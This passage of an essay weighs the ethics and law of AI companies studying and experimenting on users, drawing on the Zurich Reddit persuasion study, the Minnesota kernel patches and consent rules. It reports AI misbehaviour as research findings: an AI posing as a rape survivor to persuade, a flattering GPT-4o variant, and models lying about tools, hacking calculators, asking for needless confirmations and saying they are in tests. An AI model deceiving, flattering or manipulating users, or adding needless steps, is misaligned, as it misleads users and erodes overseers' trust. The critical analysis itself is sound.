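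The comments were probably more harmful than the team believed. In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the researchers argued that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". But The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. A researcher had supposedly checked every comment, so either the checks failed or the team had a very narrow idea of harm.

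Responsibility for the experiment became less clear afterwards. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university held the researchers responsible, saying the lead researcher had started the study only after leaving in September 2024. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she didn't yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The decision not to publish had little effect on what people know, because the abstract is still online and other researchers are studying the comments.

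### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security holes into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. Anyone can email a proposed change, or patch, to the kernel's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it. The researchers used false names to send a few short patches that appeared to fix minor faults but would have created a security hole. They planned to point out the flaw and supply a correct version once a maintainer approved a patch. They said no flawed patch from the experiment had entered the code.

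Wu and Lu hadn't consulted a review board beforehand because they didn't consider the work to be research on people. When other researchers criticised it late in 2020, Wu and Lu asked the university's board, which agreed that it was not human research. The two had presented the work as a study of the patching process, though that process consists largely of people reading patches and judging whether to trust the sender.

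In April 2021, another member of Lu's group sent the maintainers some poor patches, which he said came from a new analysis tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, thought they were another experiment. He replied that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on" and stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

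Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from people at the university and found that the great majority were sound and 39 needed fixing. The researchers had kept their patches short to waste little of the maintainers' time, and a few lines of code do take only minutes to read. Most of the work the study caused came from the loss of trust, which made the maintainers recheck years of honest contributions.

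The researchers had a reasonable case for studying this weakness, because a real attacker would not ask permission. Companies often hire people to break into their systems without warning ordinary staff, but someone in charge agrees to the test. Wu and Lu could have asked the kernel's leaders for the same permission without telling the individual reviewers.

### Censorship tests in strangers' browsers

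Encore, which Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015, measured which websites governments block. Website owners added a line of code to their pages. When someone opened one of these pages, their browser tried in the background to load a small image or other file from another site, and reported whether it had succeeded. If the file loaded for visitors in most countries but repeatedly failed in one, that country was probably blocking the site that hosted it. Burnett and Feamster collected about 141,000 measurements from 170 countries and confirmed, for example, that Pakistan, Iran and China were blocking YouTube.

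Visitors saw no sign of the test and usually had not agreed to it. A government watching internet traffic might have concluded that a visitor had tried to open a banned site. No visitor is known to have been harmed, and the researchers later limited their tests to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which many ordinary pages already made browsers contact. They also argued that asking for consent could make visitors less safe, because someone who had agreed could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the test. That may be true of people who agreed, but anyone who refused would have faced no risk from the test.

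Review boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton, the researchers' universities, declined to review Encore because it collected no identifying information and so, in their view, did not involve human subjects. SIGCOMM's programme committee accepted the paper for the conference but published a statement with it, explaining that it would have rejected the work if the researchers hadn't consulted their boards. The committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments, and it wanted future guidelines to rule out exposing users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm absent informed consent".

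### Objections that go beyond individual harm

The boards in Minnesota, Georgia and New Jersey looked mainly at whether researchers were collecting information about people. But an experiment can burden people without recording anything about them, as it did the maintainers. Zurich's committee recognised that the study involved participants and gave good advice, but it couldn't make the team follow its advice.

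Some of the harm fell on groups rather than individuals. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they were debating with people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the problem was not only deception but "willfully breaking the rules of a community". Members' trust in one another was based on those rules. One user could have agreed to debate a bot, but couldn't have waived the rules for everyone else in the thread.

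Criminals and governments already use bots on such forums, as the Zurich team could fairly point out, and members are better off knowing how persuasive the bots can be. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't give the team the right to add to it. Even a low risk wouldn't excuse the secrecy. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks.

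### Deception by statement and by omission

A person deceives by statement when they say something they believe is false to make someone else believe it. They deceive by omission when they stay silent about something that matters to another person, knowing that this person has a false belief about it and could reasonably expect to be told. The last condition is necessary because nobody can tell everyone everything. A supermarket that changes its bread supplier without telling customers doesn't deceive them, unless the new bread contains nuts and customers have reason to think it is still nut-free.

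The Zurich researchers admitted to the moderators only that they "did not disclose that an AI was used", but they also made a false statement when their AI posed as a rape survivor. Wu and Lu made false statements too, by using false names and presenting harmful patches as repairs. Encore arguably deceived nobody, because most visitors have no belief about which servers their browser contacts. But it still put other people's safety at risk, which would be objectionable even without deception.

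A company that doesn't tell a user that a model is a test version may be deceiving them by omission. Suppose the man with the deposit is assigned a new variant of a chatbot. He probably assumes that he has the same version as everyone else, which is false, but he also knows that software changes. If the variants differ only in how they lay out an answer, the difference hardly matters to him, and the company's silence isn't deceptive. But it matters a great deal if staff suspect that his variant flatters people, because he is about to rely on its advice in a dispute. The company is then letting him trust the answer while withholding something he would want to know.

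A company that doesn't tell users about an experiment can also end up making false statements to them. For example, the screen may show the name of the model a user chose while a different model writes the reply, or the assistant may deny that the user is in a test when asked. The company could avoid such denials by training its models to answer that they may be a test version and can't always tell.

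Researchers can withhold some details from participants without hiding the whole study from them. The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants that some information might be inaccurate. They agreed to take part without knowing which claims would be false, and the researchers corrected those claims afterwards.

The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made its experiment impossible. Disclosure would have changed the experiment, but other researchers have learned a lot about AI persuasion from people who knew they were in a study. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found, in four experiments with 6,923 people, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a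 charity.

An even closer alternative is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not which views the chatbot would try to change. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. One openly persuasive conversation moved a different group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

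Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been more guarded because they knew about the study. However, that caution can't explain why four in ten of those with the persuasive chatbot never encountered an argument about basic income. People on r/ChangeMyView had asked for arguments, so the Zurich result is probably weak evidence of how far a chatbot could sway people who came to it for help with a recipe.

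### Archived posts and live people

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView did not object to all research on their forum, and they cited a study by OpenAI as a more ethical way to learn how persuasive AI is. OpenAI took existing posts from the forum, had its models write replies in a closed environment, and asked human testers to compare them with replies by real members. The people who wrote the posts never saw the AI's arguments.

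One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to give researchers data and help, especially if they asked first. The Zurich team hadn't asked, and it was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". The distinction makes sense because if OpenAI's models had written the same false story about surviving rape, testers would have marked it down or believed it, but no real survivor would have confided in the account that posted it.

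The distinction still does not make all archived material free to use. In Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, researchers explain why they retracted a paper on public posts. They had ethical approval and had not changed what anyone saw, but members of the community they studied were distressed to find themselves in the paper. Moderators can say what a forum's rules allow, but they can't consent on behalf of each person who posted there.

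The contrast supports replaying old conversations rather than testing a doubtful model on live users, because nobody acts on the replayed answer. It gives weaker support to using the conversations at all. People on r/ChangeMyView wrote for an audience of millions and asked strangers to respond, while the man with the deposit wrote to a chatbot in a conversation that felt private. OpenAI's study of the forum therefore doesn't show that chatbot users would accept having their chats used the same way.

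### How company practices compare

| Company practice | Closest case | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old chats with a new model | OpenAI's test on archived posts | The writer never receives the new reply | The chats were private |
| Having people read old chats | The retracted study of public posts | Strangers study words meant for someone else | The chats were private, so the objection is stronger |
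| Testing a variant that staff suspect of flattery | The Reddit experiment | People who weren't asked may be misled about things that matter to them | Users know that they are talking to AI |
| Changing a coding tool without notice | The Linux patches | People lose time to faults that someone else introduced | The company is trying to improve the tool |
| Trying out an agent that contacts outsiders | Encore | The risk reaches people who have no dealings with the experimenter | A user asked the agent to act |

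Testing two acceptable layouts or tones differs from all of these cases because it uses no false identity, wastes little effort, endangers no bystanders and breaks no community's rules.

A company also has a relationship with its users that the researchers in these cases lacked, and this partly justifies its tests. A user comes to the chatbot for an answer, and the company has to give one from some version of its model, whereas the Zurich team had no need to reply to anybody. The user also knows that AI wrote the answer, while the forum's members believed they were arguing with people. If a variant turns out to be faulty, the company knows who received it and can tell them, but Encore's researchers could not have told their anonymous visitors.

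The same relationship makes secrecy harder to excuse. The man expects the company to be on his side, whereas people on r/ChangeMyView expect opponents who want to win the argument. The Zurich team inferred personal details from 100 public posts and comments, but a chatbot company may have months of private conversations. It can also ask him for consent far more easily, because he has an account and is already using its product. The company also stands to make money from what it learns.

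Chatbot users also have no moderators to represent them. The volunteer moderators of r/ChangeMyView knew the forum's rules, could complain to a university on members' behalf, and said they would have refused the experiment if the researchers had asked. A chatbot company writes the rules, runs the tests and handles the complaints itself. Users who object have to find one another before they can complain together, as they did when ChatGPT began switching models.

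A company's relationship with its users does not justify what it does to other people. For example, a company might give some programmers a new version of its coding agent, and the agent might send plausible but faulty patches to an open-source project. Unlike the programmers, the maintainers who had to read the patches would not have chosen the tool. They would be in much the same position as the maintainers in the Minnesota experiment, except that nobody would be ready to tell them which patches were bad. The company could reduce this risk by keeping new agents away from outside projects until it had tested them on copies of the code, or by asking the maintainers whether they were willing to help.

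## Which activities research rules cover, and when they excuse consent

An American AI company that funds its own research on its users usually doesn't need a review board's permission. The main federal regulations on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The rule gets its name because many agencies have adopted the same text. The Social Security Administration, for example, defines research in the same words as the Department of Health and Human Services does in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021).

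Where the rule applies, a study may have to go to an institutional review board. The board must have at least five members, including one who is not mainly a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study can't take part in decisions about it. The board can demand changes, refuse approval, or stop a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. No federal law required a similarly independent reviewer to approve OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update or Meta's test of a chatbot trained to earn heart reactions.

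Tene and Polonetsky (2021), in *Beyond IRBs*, point out that universities and businesses now analyse huge databases and online posts with little or no opportunity to ask the people concerned for consent, or even to tell them. A chatbot company has more opportunity to do both than someone studying old public posts, because it can show users a message when they log in.

### Research, quality improvement and safety monitoring

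HHS defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which roughly means conclusions that hold beyond the place where the researchers gathered the data. Hospitals distinguish research from quality improvement, in which an organisation studies its own work to improve it, and from safety monitoring, in which someone watches a treatment or product in use so that they can act if it causes harm. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (2018) calls the many ways companies study people "learning activities", and only some of these count as research on human subjects.

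An employee could read the conversation about the deposit for any of these purposes. If she wanted to know whether language models in general make more false claims to worried people, that would be research. She might instead want her company's chatbot to invent fewer searches, or to check that last week's release is working properly. In every case she would learn the same things about the man's divorce.

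A well-known American dispute over what counts as research involved a hospital checklist. In the mid-2000s, a team from Johns Hopkins University had more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan follow a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands, when putting tubes into patients' large veins. The units counted infections, which fell by up to two-thirds. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections decided that the project was research and had not gone through the proper review. After an outcry, the office accepted that hospitals could keep using the checklist and counting infections as part of ordinary care, and said that a review board could probably have waived consent for the original study. The dispute was entirely about studying the results, since nobody thought a hospital needed patients' consent to make doctors wash their hands.

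People usually distinguish research from monitoring by whether the knowledge is general, whether the organisation publishes it, and what the organisation intended. OpenAI's paper on deployment simulation is a good test case for all three criteria because it reports on a company's monitoring of its own models.

Publication is the easiest sign that a project is research to check, but the least reliable. The Office for Human Research Protections tells hospitals that planning to publish an account of a quality improvement project doesn't make it research, and that a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it. If publication settled the question, a company could escape the rules by keeping its results secret.

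Intent is closer to the legal definition, which depends on what a study is designed to do. But OpenAI wanted both to learn how GPT-5.4 would behave and to show that its method worked. A company with two aims can emphasise whichever suits it, although what it calls the work makes no legal difference. Under the HHS definition, a programme whose main purpose is to provide a service can still include research.

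The generality of the knowledge is the most useful of the three. The rate at which GPT-5.4 lied about tools describes only one product, but the claim that replaying old conversations predicts large changes better than difficult prompts do concerns a method any developer could use. Williams and colleagues also registered their forecasts before the release, which helps to convince outsiders but wouldn't be necessary for a company just checking its own model. Developing and validating the method therefore looks like research, while running it before each later release looks like monitoring.

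This distinction is a poor guide to when a company should ask for consent, because users' conversations go through the same steps either way. The man with the deposit has much more reason to care whether a person reads his words and whether the company changes the answer he gets than whether the results apply to other companies' models.

### Human subjects and de-identified data

Research falls under the Common Rule only if it involves a human subject. Under HHS's definition, a living person is a human subject in two situations. In the first, an investigator obtains information about the person by interacting with them or intervening. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, so giving them a different variant of a chatbot would count. In the second, an investigator obtains or uses the person's private information and could readily work out whose it is.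 Private information includes anything that people provide for a specific purpose and reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a chat about a deposit.

If researchers only read, replay or count old chats and can't readily identify anyone, their study has no human subjects and falls outside the rule. De-identification doesn't take an A/B test outside the rule, because people given different variants in order to study the effects are human subjects even if the researchers never learn their names.

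Researchers may also start with chats that identify people. One exemption lets them reuse information from another setting if they record it in a form that doesn't readily reveal who anyone is, don't contact the people, and don't try to identify them. An employee could see the man's name and street, write down only that the assistant claimed to have run a search it hadn't, and not need his consent. Another exemption covers publicly available information, which would fit OpenAI's use of archived posts from r/ChangeMyView but not private chats.

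The word "readily" is becoming harder to apply. At least every four years, HHS and the other agencies must re-examine what counts as identifiable and consider which new techniques can make anonymous information identifiable. Claude has recognised one journalist by her writing style, so a transcript may count as identifiable even after software has removed the user's name.

Extending the Common Rule to AI companies would therefore change less than people worried about their chats might hope. Most reading, replaying and counting could continue without consent as long as the company removed identifying details, and much of the rest might count as monitoring. The extension would mainly affect variant tests that the company designs to produce general knowledge. If the company kept these tests secret, they wouldn't qualify for the exemption for harmless interventions such as online games and puzzles,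 which covers only adults who have agreed in advance. The company would then need users' consent or a waiver.

### The five conditions for a waiver

Under the HHS rules, a review board can waive consent if it finds and documents that the study meets these conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
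3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research with that information in any other form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. The researchers will give subjects further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The table applies the conditions to the four practices as if each were research under the rule.

| Condition | Transcript review | Replay | Aggregate analysis | Variant |
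|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Usually, if software removes identifying details; doubtful for chats about crimes or crises | Yes, if the data stay secure | Yes for most people; less clear for small groups | Yes for layout or mild changes of tone; no if staff suspect a harmful fault |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Hard to show, because common faults need few chats | More plausible for rare faults, which need very large samples | More plausible, because leaving people out can distort the totals | Hard to show, because small tests can use volunteers |
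| Identifiable data needed | Names no; the story itself often yes | Names no; some context yes | No for the results; the model still reads the chats | No; a random code can keep a user in one group |
| Rights and welfare | Fails for people who refused, and doubtful where the assistant promised secrecy | Met if the company leaves out people who refused | Met if the company leaves out people who refused and checks for harm to groups | Met only if both versions are acceptable |
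| Later information | A general notice is possible | A general notice is possible | The company can publish its findings | The company can tell each user, and should if the variant proved faulty |

A replay does well on this test. A model variant that staff suspect of flattering users fails the minimal-risk condition, so a board can't excuse consent even if the other conditions are met.

HHS defines research as minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Daily life now includes chatbots that flatter people, so a company could argue that a sycophantic variant adds no unusual risk. That argument would get easier to make as ordinary products got worse. A review board can avoid this problem by comparing the variant with a chatbot that gives sound advice.

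The definition also depends on which harms researchers anticipate, and a company may not anticipate a harm it hasn't looked for. An independent board might have asked why OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had no measure of sycophancy.

Chatbot companies would probably have the most trouble meeting the practicability requirement. A federal advisory committee recommended in 2008 that boards not judge practicability solely on convenience, cost or speed. A company that regularly shows pop-ups to all its users can't easily claim that asking them is impossible. It would have to show that asking would ruin the study, for example because the people who agreed differed too much from those who refused.

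A board may approve a consent form that leaves out some details instead of waiving consent. A company could then tell volunteers that it was comparing two versions of a chatbot without mentioning that it was measuring flattery. The study would still have to meet all five conditions. The FDA, which regulates drugs in the United States, decided in December 2023 to let boards waive or alter consent for some clinical investigations with no more than minimal risk.

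If a person refuses broad consent, which is permission to store identifiable information and use it in future studies, HHS does not let a review board later waive consent for that use. A chatbot's training setting falls well short of broad consent, which requires a description of the kinds of research, the risks and how long the data will be kept. But the same principle suits training settings well, and OpenAI followed something like it by replaying only chats from users who had left model improvement on.

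Because of this bar, researchers who ask for consent and are refused can no longer get a waiver that they might have got by not asking. A company that cared only about getting data would therefore have a reason not to ask.

### The comparison with drug safety

HHS does not treat public health surveillance as research. The exclusion covers work that a public health authority conducts, supports, requests, orders, requires or authorises to detect threats to public health. HHS's examples include "increases in injuries from using consumer products". Defenders of AI monitoring could reasonably say that searching for delusions among chatbot users is much the same.

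Drug safety is the closest model. Trials before approval are too small to reveal rare side effects, just as test suites are too small to reveal rare faults in a chatbot. If a drug seriously harms 1 person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a three in four chance of including no cases. In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Three years later, Congress told the FDA to build a system to find such dangers in ordinary medical records.

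The system, called Sentinel, lets the FDA study patient records that insurers and health systems keep on their own computers. For example, the FDA might want to know whether people who start a new painkiller have more heart attacks within 90 days than people who start an older one. Its staff write a program, and the insurers and health systems run it on their records and send back mostly counts and summaries. Nobody asks the patients for consent. In 2010 the Office for Human Research Protections determined that the Common Rule did not apply to Sentinel's activities.

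There are good reasons to monitor drugs for side effects without asking patients for consent. Asking millions of people would take so long that more of them would be hurt in the meantime, and those who refused might differ from the rest in ways that hid a side effect. Every patient also benefits from learning that a drug is dangerous. The same reasons apply to looking for a rare chatbot fault that misleads people about their health.

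But OpenAI and Anthropic hold the records for their own models, choose the questions and decide whether anyone sees the answers, while the painkiller's manufacturer does none of these things in Sentinel. A drug company must also report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them, and the FDA can demand a new warning or withdraw its approval. No regulator had the results when OpenAI's A/B test favoured a version that the company's specialists disliked.

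This difference matters legally as well as morally. The surveillance exclusion applies only when a public health authority is involved, and a company can't authorise itself. The same search for delusional users would be much closer to drug surveillance if a health agency had ordered it, written the questions and received the results. Anthropic's 2026 pilot moved slightly in that direction by letting outside groups write questions, but Anthropic chose the groups and could withhold results.

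The records also differ, since a medical database might show a diagnosis, a prescription and a date, while a chat can also describe a quarrel that came before the prescription. Patients also know that insurers see their claims. But Sentinel gives patients no setting like the one that kept some ChatGPT users out of deployment simulation, so OpenAI gave people more choice in this respect.

### Whether Maryland law reaches private companies

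Maryland removes the Common Rule's main limit by requiring all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even where they would not otherwise apply (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). Joseph Curran, then the state's attorney general, explained in a letter that the bill would extend the federal rules to research without federal money but keep the federal exemptions (Maryland Attorney General, 2002).

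In September 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken this law. Their reasoning has four steps.

1. The law covers all research on human subjects, whoever pays for it.
2. The companies ran systematic tests to learn how people behave, which is research.
3. They changed what users saw, which makes those users human subjects.
4. They obtained neither informed consent nor a review board's approval, so the tests were illegal.

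According to MediaPost, the professors asked Doug Gansler, then Maryland's attorney general, to seek a court order against further experiments without consent. They wrote that nobody had told the users they were in a study, and that Facebook "has not told them to this day". Witte (2014) reported that Gansler promised to review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. A Facebook spokesman said the company didn't believe the law applied.

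The second step is the weakest. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objects that the companies were improving their own services, not seeking generalisable knowledge. It adds that, on Grimmelmann's reading, a review board could be needed for a blog that tested two headlines or a company that asked people whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi.

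Some of these consequences don't follow. The Common Rule exempts most anonymous surveys and taste tests of ordinary food, and Maryland kept the taste-test exemption. A blogger who compares two headlines learns which one readers click and probably isn't trying to learn anything more general. But the objection is stronger for anything between a headline test and a psychology experiment, because a company can easily learn something general about people while improving a page.

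Grimmelmann's argument is much more persuasive against Facebook than against OkCupid. Facebook's study made a claim about human emotions in a scientific journal, and two of its authors were academics, so it is hard to describe as mere product improvement. OkCupid mainly wanted to know whether its matching formula worked. In *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014), a post on his blog, The Laboratorium, Grimmelmann had himself distinguished Facebook's ordinary marketing tests from what it does when it "hops the fence" into regulated research.

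Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, warns of "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids both review and consent by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one. His main example is Cornell's part in the Facebook study. The same could happen if a university researcher designed an experiment on a chatbot's users, let the company run it and analysed only the totals. Researchers who use a privacy tool because it protects people are not laundering, but a board would have to look at the whole project to tell the difference.

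The argument about Maryland law best fits Meta's live test of its chatbot trained to earn heart reactions, because Meta published the test as part of a general method for training on feedback. It fits deployment simulation poorly, because Maryland keeps the exemption for information that researchers record without identifying anyone. The Maryland Attorney General's page describes the law as covering "all research conducted in Maryland", so a company elsewhere could also dispute that it does research there. That objection is weaker for a live test, which changes what a user in Baltimore sees, than for a simulation that replays conversations entirely on a server that may be in another state.

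The law has produced little enforcement against technology companies. Gansler left office in January 2015 without bringing a case against Facebook or OkCupid, so no court settled the argument. The 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health* lets the attorney general seek an injunction to prevent unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted. If the law did apply to an AI company, the board reviewing its research would have to show the minutes to anyone who asked, after removing confidential parts, so users might be able to read how the board had weighed the risks of a test.

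Grimmelmann and Henry also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They argued that hiding research could be a deceptive business practice, because a reasonable consumer would want to know about it before choosing a service. This argument doesn't depend on whether a test sought generalisable knowledge, so it would also apply to a secret product test if the test was important enough to affect people's choices.

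### The proposed DETOUR Act

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act would have regulated online experiments directly. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019 and again in 2021 and 2023. Congress has never passed it, so it places no duties on AI companies.

The bill would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent. The services would also have had to tell users regularly about experiments meant to increase engagement, set up an independent review board, and register the board with the FTC.

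The bill would very probably have covered OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o, because the test divided people into groups and measured whether they came back. It would probably not cover a replay or an aggregate study, because neither treats some users differently from others. The bill therefore matches what matters to users better than the Common Rule does, and a company could not avoid it by saying it only wanted to improve its product.

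The bill's weakness is the phrase "behavioural or psychological". Nearly every change to a chatbot affects behaviour, including one that makes answers shorter. If the phrase is read broadly, OpenAI would need consent for trivial comparisons, and users would soon click through the requests without reading them. The company could also read it narrowly and call a change of personality a technical update. The bill covers comparisons but not launches, so a company could have avoided the consent requirement by giving everyone the new version at once, which in April 2025 was far more dangerous than running a comparison.

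### Consent and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires consent for some tests on the public, but not for most tests of chatbots. Article 60 covers trials of high-risk AI systems in real conditions before a company puts them on the market. These include systems that rank job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets public benefits. The company must submit a plan to a national authority for approval, and the trial can normally last up to six months and be extended once by the same length. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

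To get consent under Article 61, the company must explain the trial's purpose, length and possible inconvenience in clear terms before it starts, and tell people how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and can then ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. The company must record their consent and give them a copy. Law enforcement trials are exempt from consent where asking for it would prevent the trial, provided that the trial doesn't harm the people concerned and the authorities delete their data afterwards.

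Suppose a company tests an unreleased system that ranks applicants for a warehouse job. Articles 60 and 61 require that an applicant have the chance to refuse, and that someone be able to disregard the ranking if the system wrongly puts her last. The articles don't apply if the same company gives her a more flattering variant of its general chatbot while she prepares for the interview, although she could also lose the job because of bad advice. The chatbot is already on the market, and using it for an important decision does not by itself make it high-risk.

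Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind until as late as December 2027, but those requirements are in a different chapter of the Act.

European policy encourages more monitoring of the models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe harm on a large scale. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

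The code commits these companies to monitoring their models after release. Its suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, setting up channels for anonymous reports, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks they must consider, so a study like Anthropic's work on disempowerment could help a company meet its commitments. The code contains no instruction to ask users before analysing their conversations, though the GDPR still applies to any personal data in them.

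A company that has promised a regulator to look for large-scale manipulation has a better reason to analyse chats than one that is just curious. But the code is about severe risks, and much of the misalignment that companies look for is far milder. For example, a model's false claim to have checked tenancy law is unlikely to create a systemic risk, so a company that reads conversations to find such faults can't use the code to justify not asking users for consent.

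## Whether users could be asked, and what can stand in for asking

AI companies could ask users before studying their conversations. Anthropic used a pop-up in 2025 to ask every consumer user about training, and a similar one could cover research on misalignment. The main argument against asking is that it would spoil the results.

1. People who know that someone is watching behave differently.
2. People who agree to take part differ from people who refuse.
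3. Rare faults show up only in huge samples.
4. So a study limited to people who agreed would miss the faults that matter most.

### Whether knowing about a study changes what people write

Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by being studied the Hawthorne effect, after an American factory where workers in the 1920s seemed to produce more whenever researchers paid attention to them. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure it. According to *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, the effect is real but nobody knows how large it is, and even signing a consent form might influence people.

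The best recent figures come from *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026), which pooled nine studies and found that 15 per cent of participants said a camera had changed what they did. The studies were mostly weak and their results varied widely, but several suggested that people relax over time. A chatbot user who agreed to research six months ago may likewise give it little thought.

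Evidence from chatbots is more limited. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a chatbot account and interviewed 36. People adjusted their behaviour because others on the account could see their chats. But those others could recognise them. Someone might not want his sister to see his question about divorce, but not mind if an engineer saw it with his name removed.

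A company can avoid the problem by asking for consent after the conversation has ended. If it asks in June to replay the May chat of the man with the deposit, he can still refuse, but the request can't have affected what he wrote.

The companies' position is also in tension with the notices they already publish, which explain that they may study chats. Users who have understood those notices would learn little from a pop-up and shouldn't change their behaviour much, so a large change would mean the notices hadn't informed them.

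### How far volunteers can mislead

Suppose that 10 per cent of a chatbot's users opt in to research. A fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 of their conversations and in 50 of every 100,000 of everyone else's. If all users chat equally often, the true rate is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 per 100,000, but a study of the volunteers would find 10. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 46.

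A company can partly correct this selection bias if it knows why the groups differ. For example, the fault might occur in 5 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations and 1,005 of every 100,000 about personal troubles. If such troubles come up in 0.5 per cent of the volunteers' conversations and 4.5 per cent of everyone else's, the fault rates are 10 and 50 per 100,000. The company can then weight the volunteers' conversations so that personal troubles make up 4.1 per cent of them, as they do across the whole service, which raises its estimate from 10 to 46.

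The correction fails if volunteers who discuss their troubles differ from non-volunteers who do the same. It also requires a count of topics across all users, so the company would still have to run an aggregate analysis of chats from people who hadn't volunteered.

OpenAI's published studies already leave people out. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people whose settings allowed it, and they caution that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. They checked their forecasts against the same kind of traffic, so their results can't show how well the method works for people who opted out. If OpenAI can use these studies to guide releases, it can't dismiss an opt-in study merely because some people are missing. But an opt-in study would probably miss many more people than an opt-out one, and could be more biased.

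A company could measure the bias from relying on volunteers by inviting a random group of users whose chats it is already allowed to study to join a volunteer panel, then comparing those who accept with those who ignore the invitation. If both groups encounter faults about equally often, the company can rely on volunteers. If one group encounters them five times as often as the other, the company knows how inaccurate the panel's results would be.

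Consent is hardest to get from people who are losing touch with reality. Anthropic's disempowerment study found that Claude confirmed some users' belief that they were under surveillance. People with that belief are unlikely to volunteer for a study of their chats.

### What 10,000 conversations can reveal

If a fault occurs in a proportion p of conversations, a sample of about 3/p conversations has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one case. A panel of 10,000 conversations therefore has that chance of containing a fault that occurs 30 times in every 100,000. The table applies this rule to some of the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4. It assumes that volunteers encounter the faults as often as other users and that the judge recognises every case.

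| Fault | Cases per 100,000 | Expected cases in 10,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it knows to be unfounded | 322.3 | 32 | Nearly 100% |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 21 | Nearly 100% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 1.8 | 83% |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Saying it is in a test | 2.2 | 0.2 | 20% |

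The panel would probably reveal six of the nine kinds of misalignment in that study, but it would be much worse at measuring how common they are. With three or four cases of calculator hacking, the company couldn't tell whether the rate had doubled since the last release.

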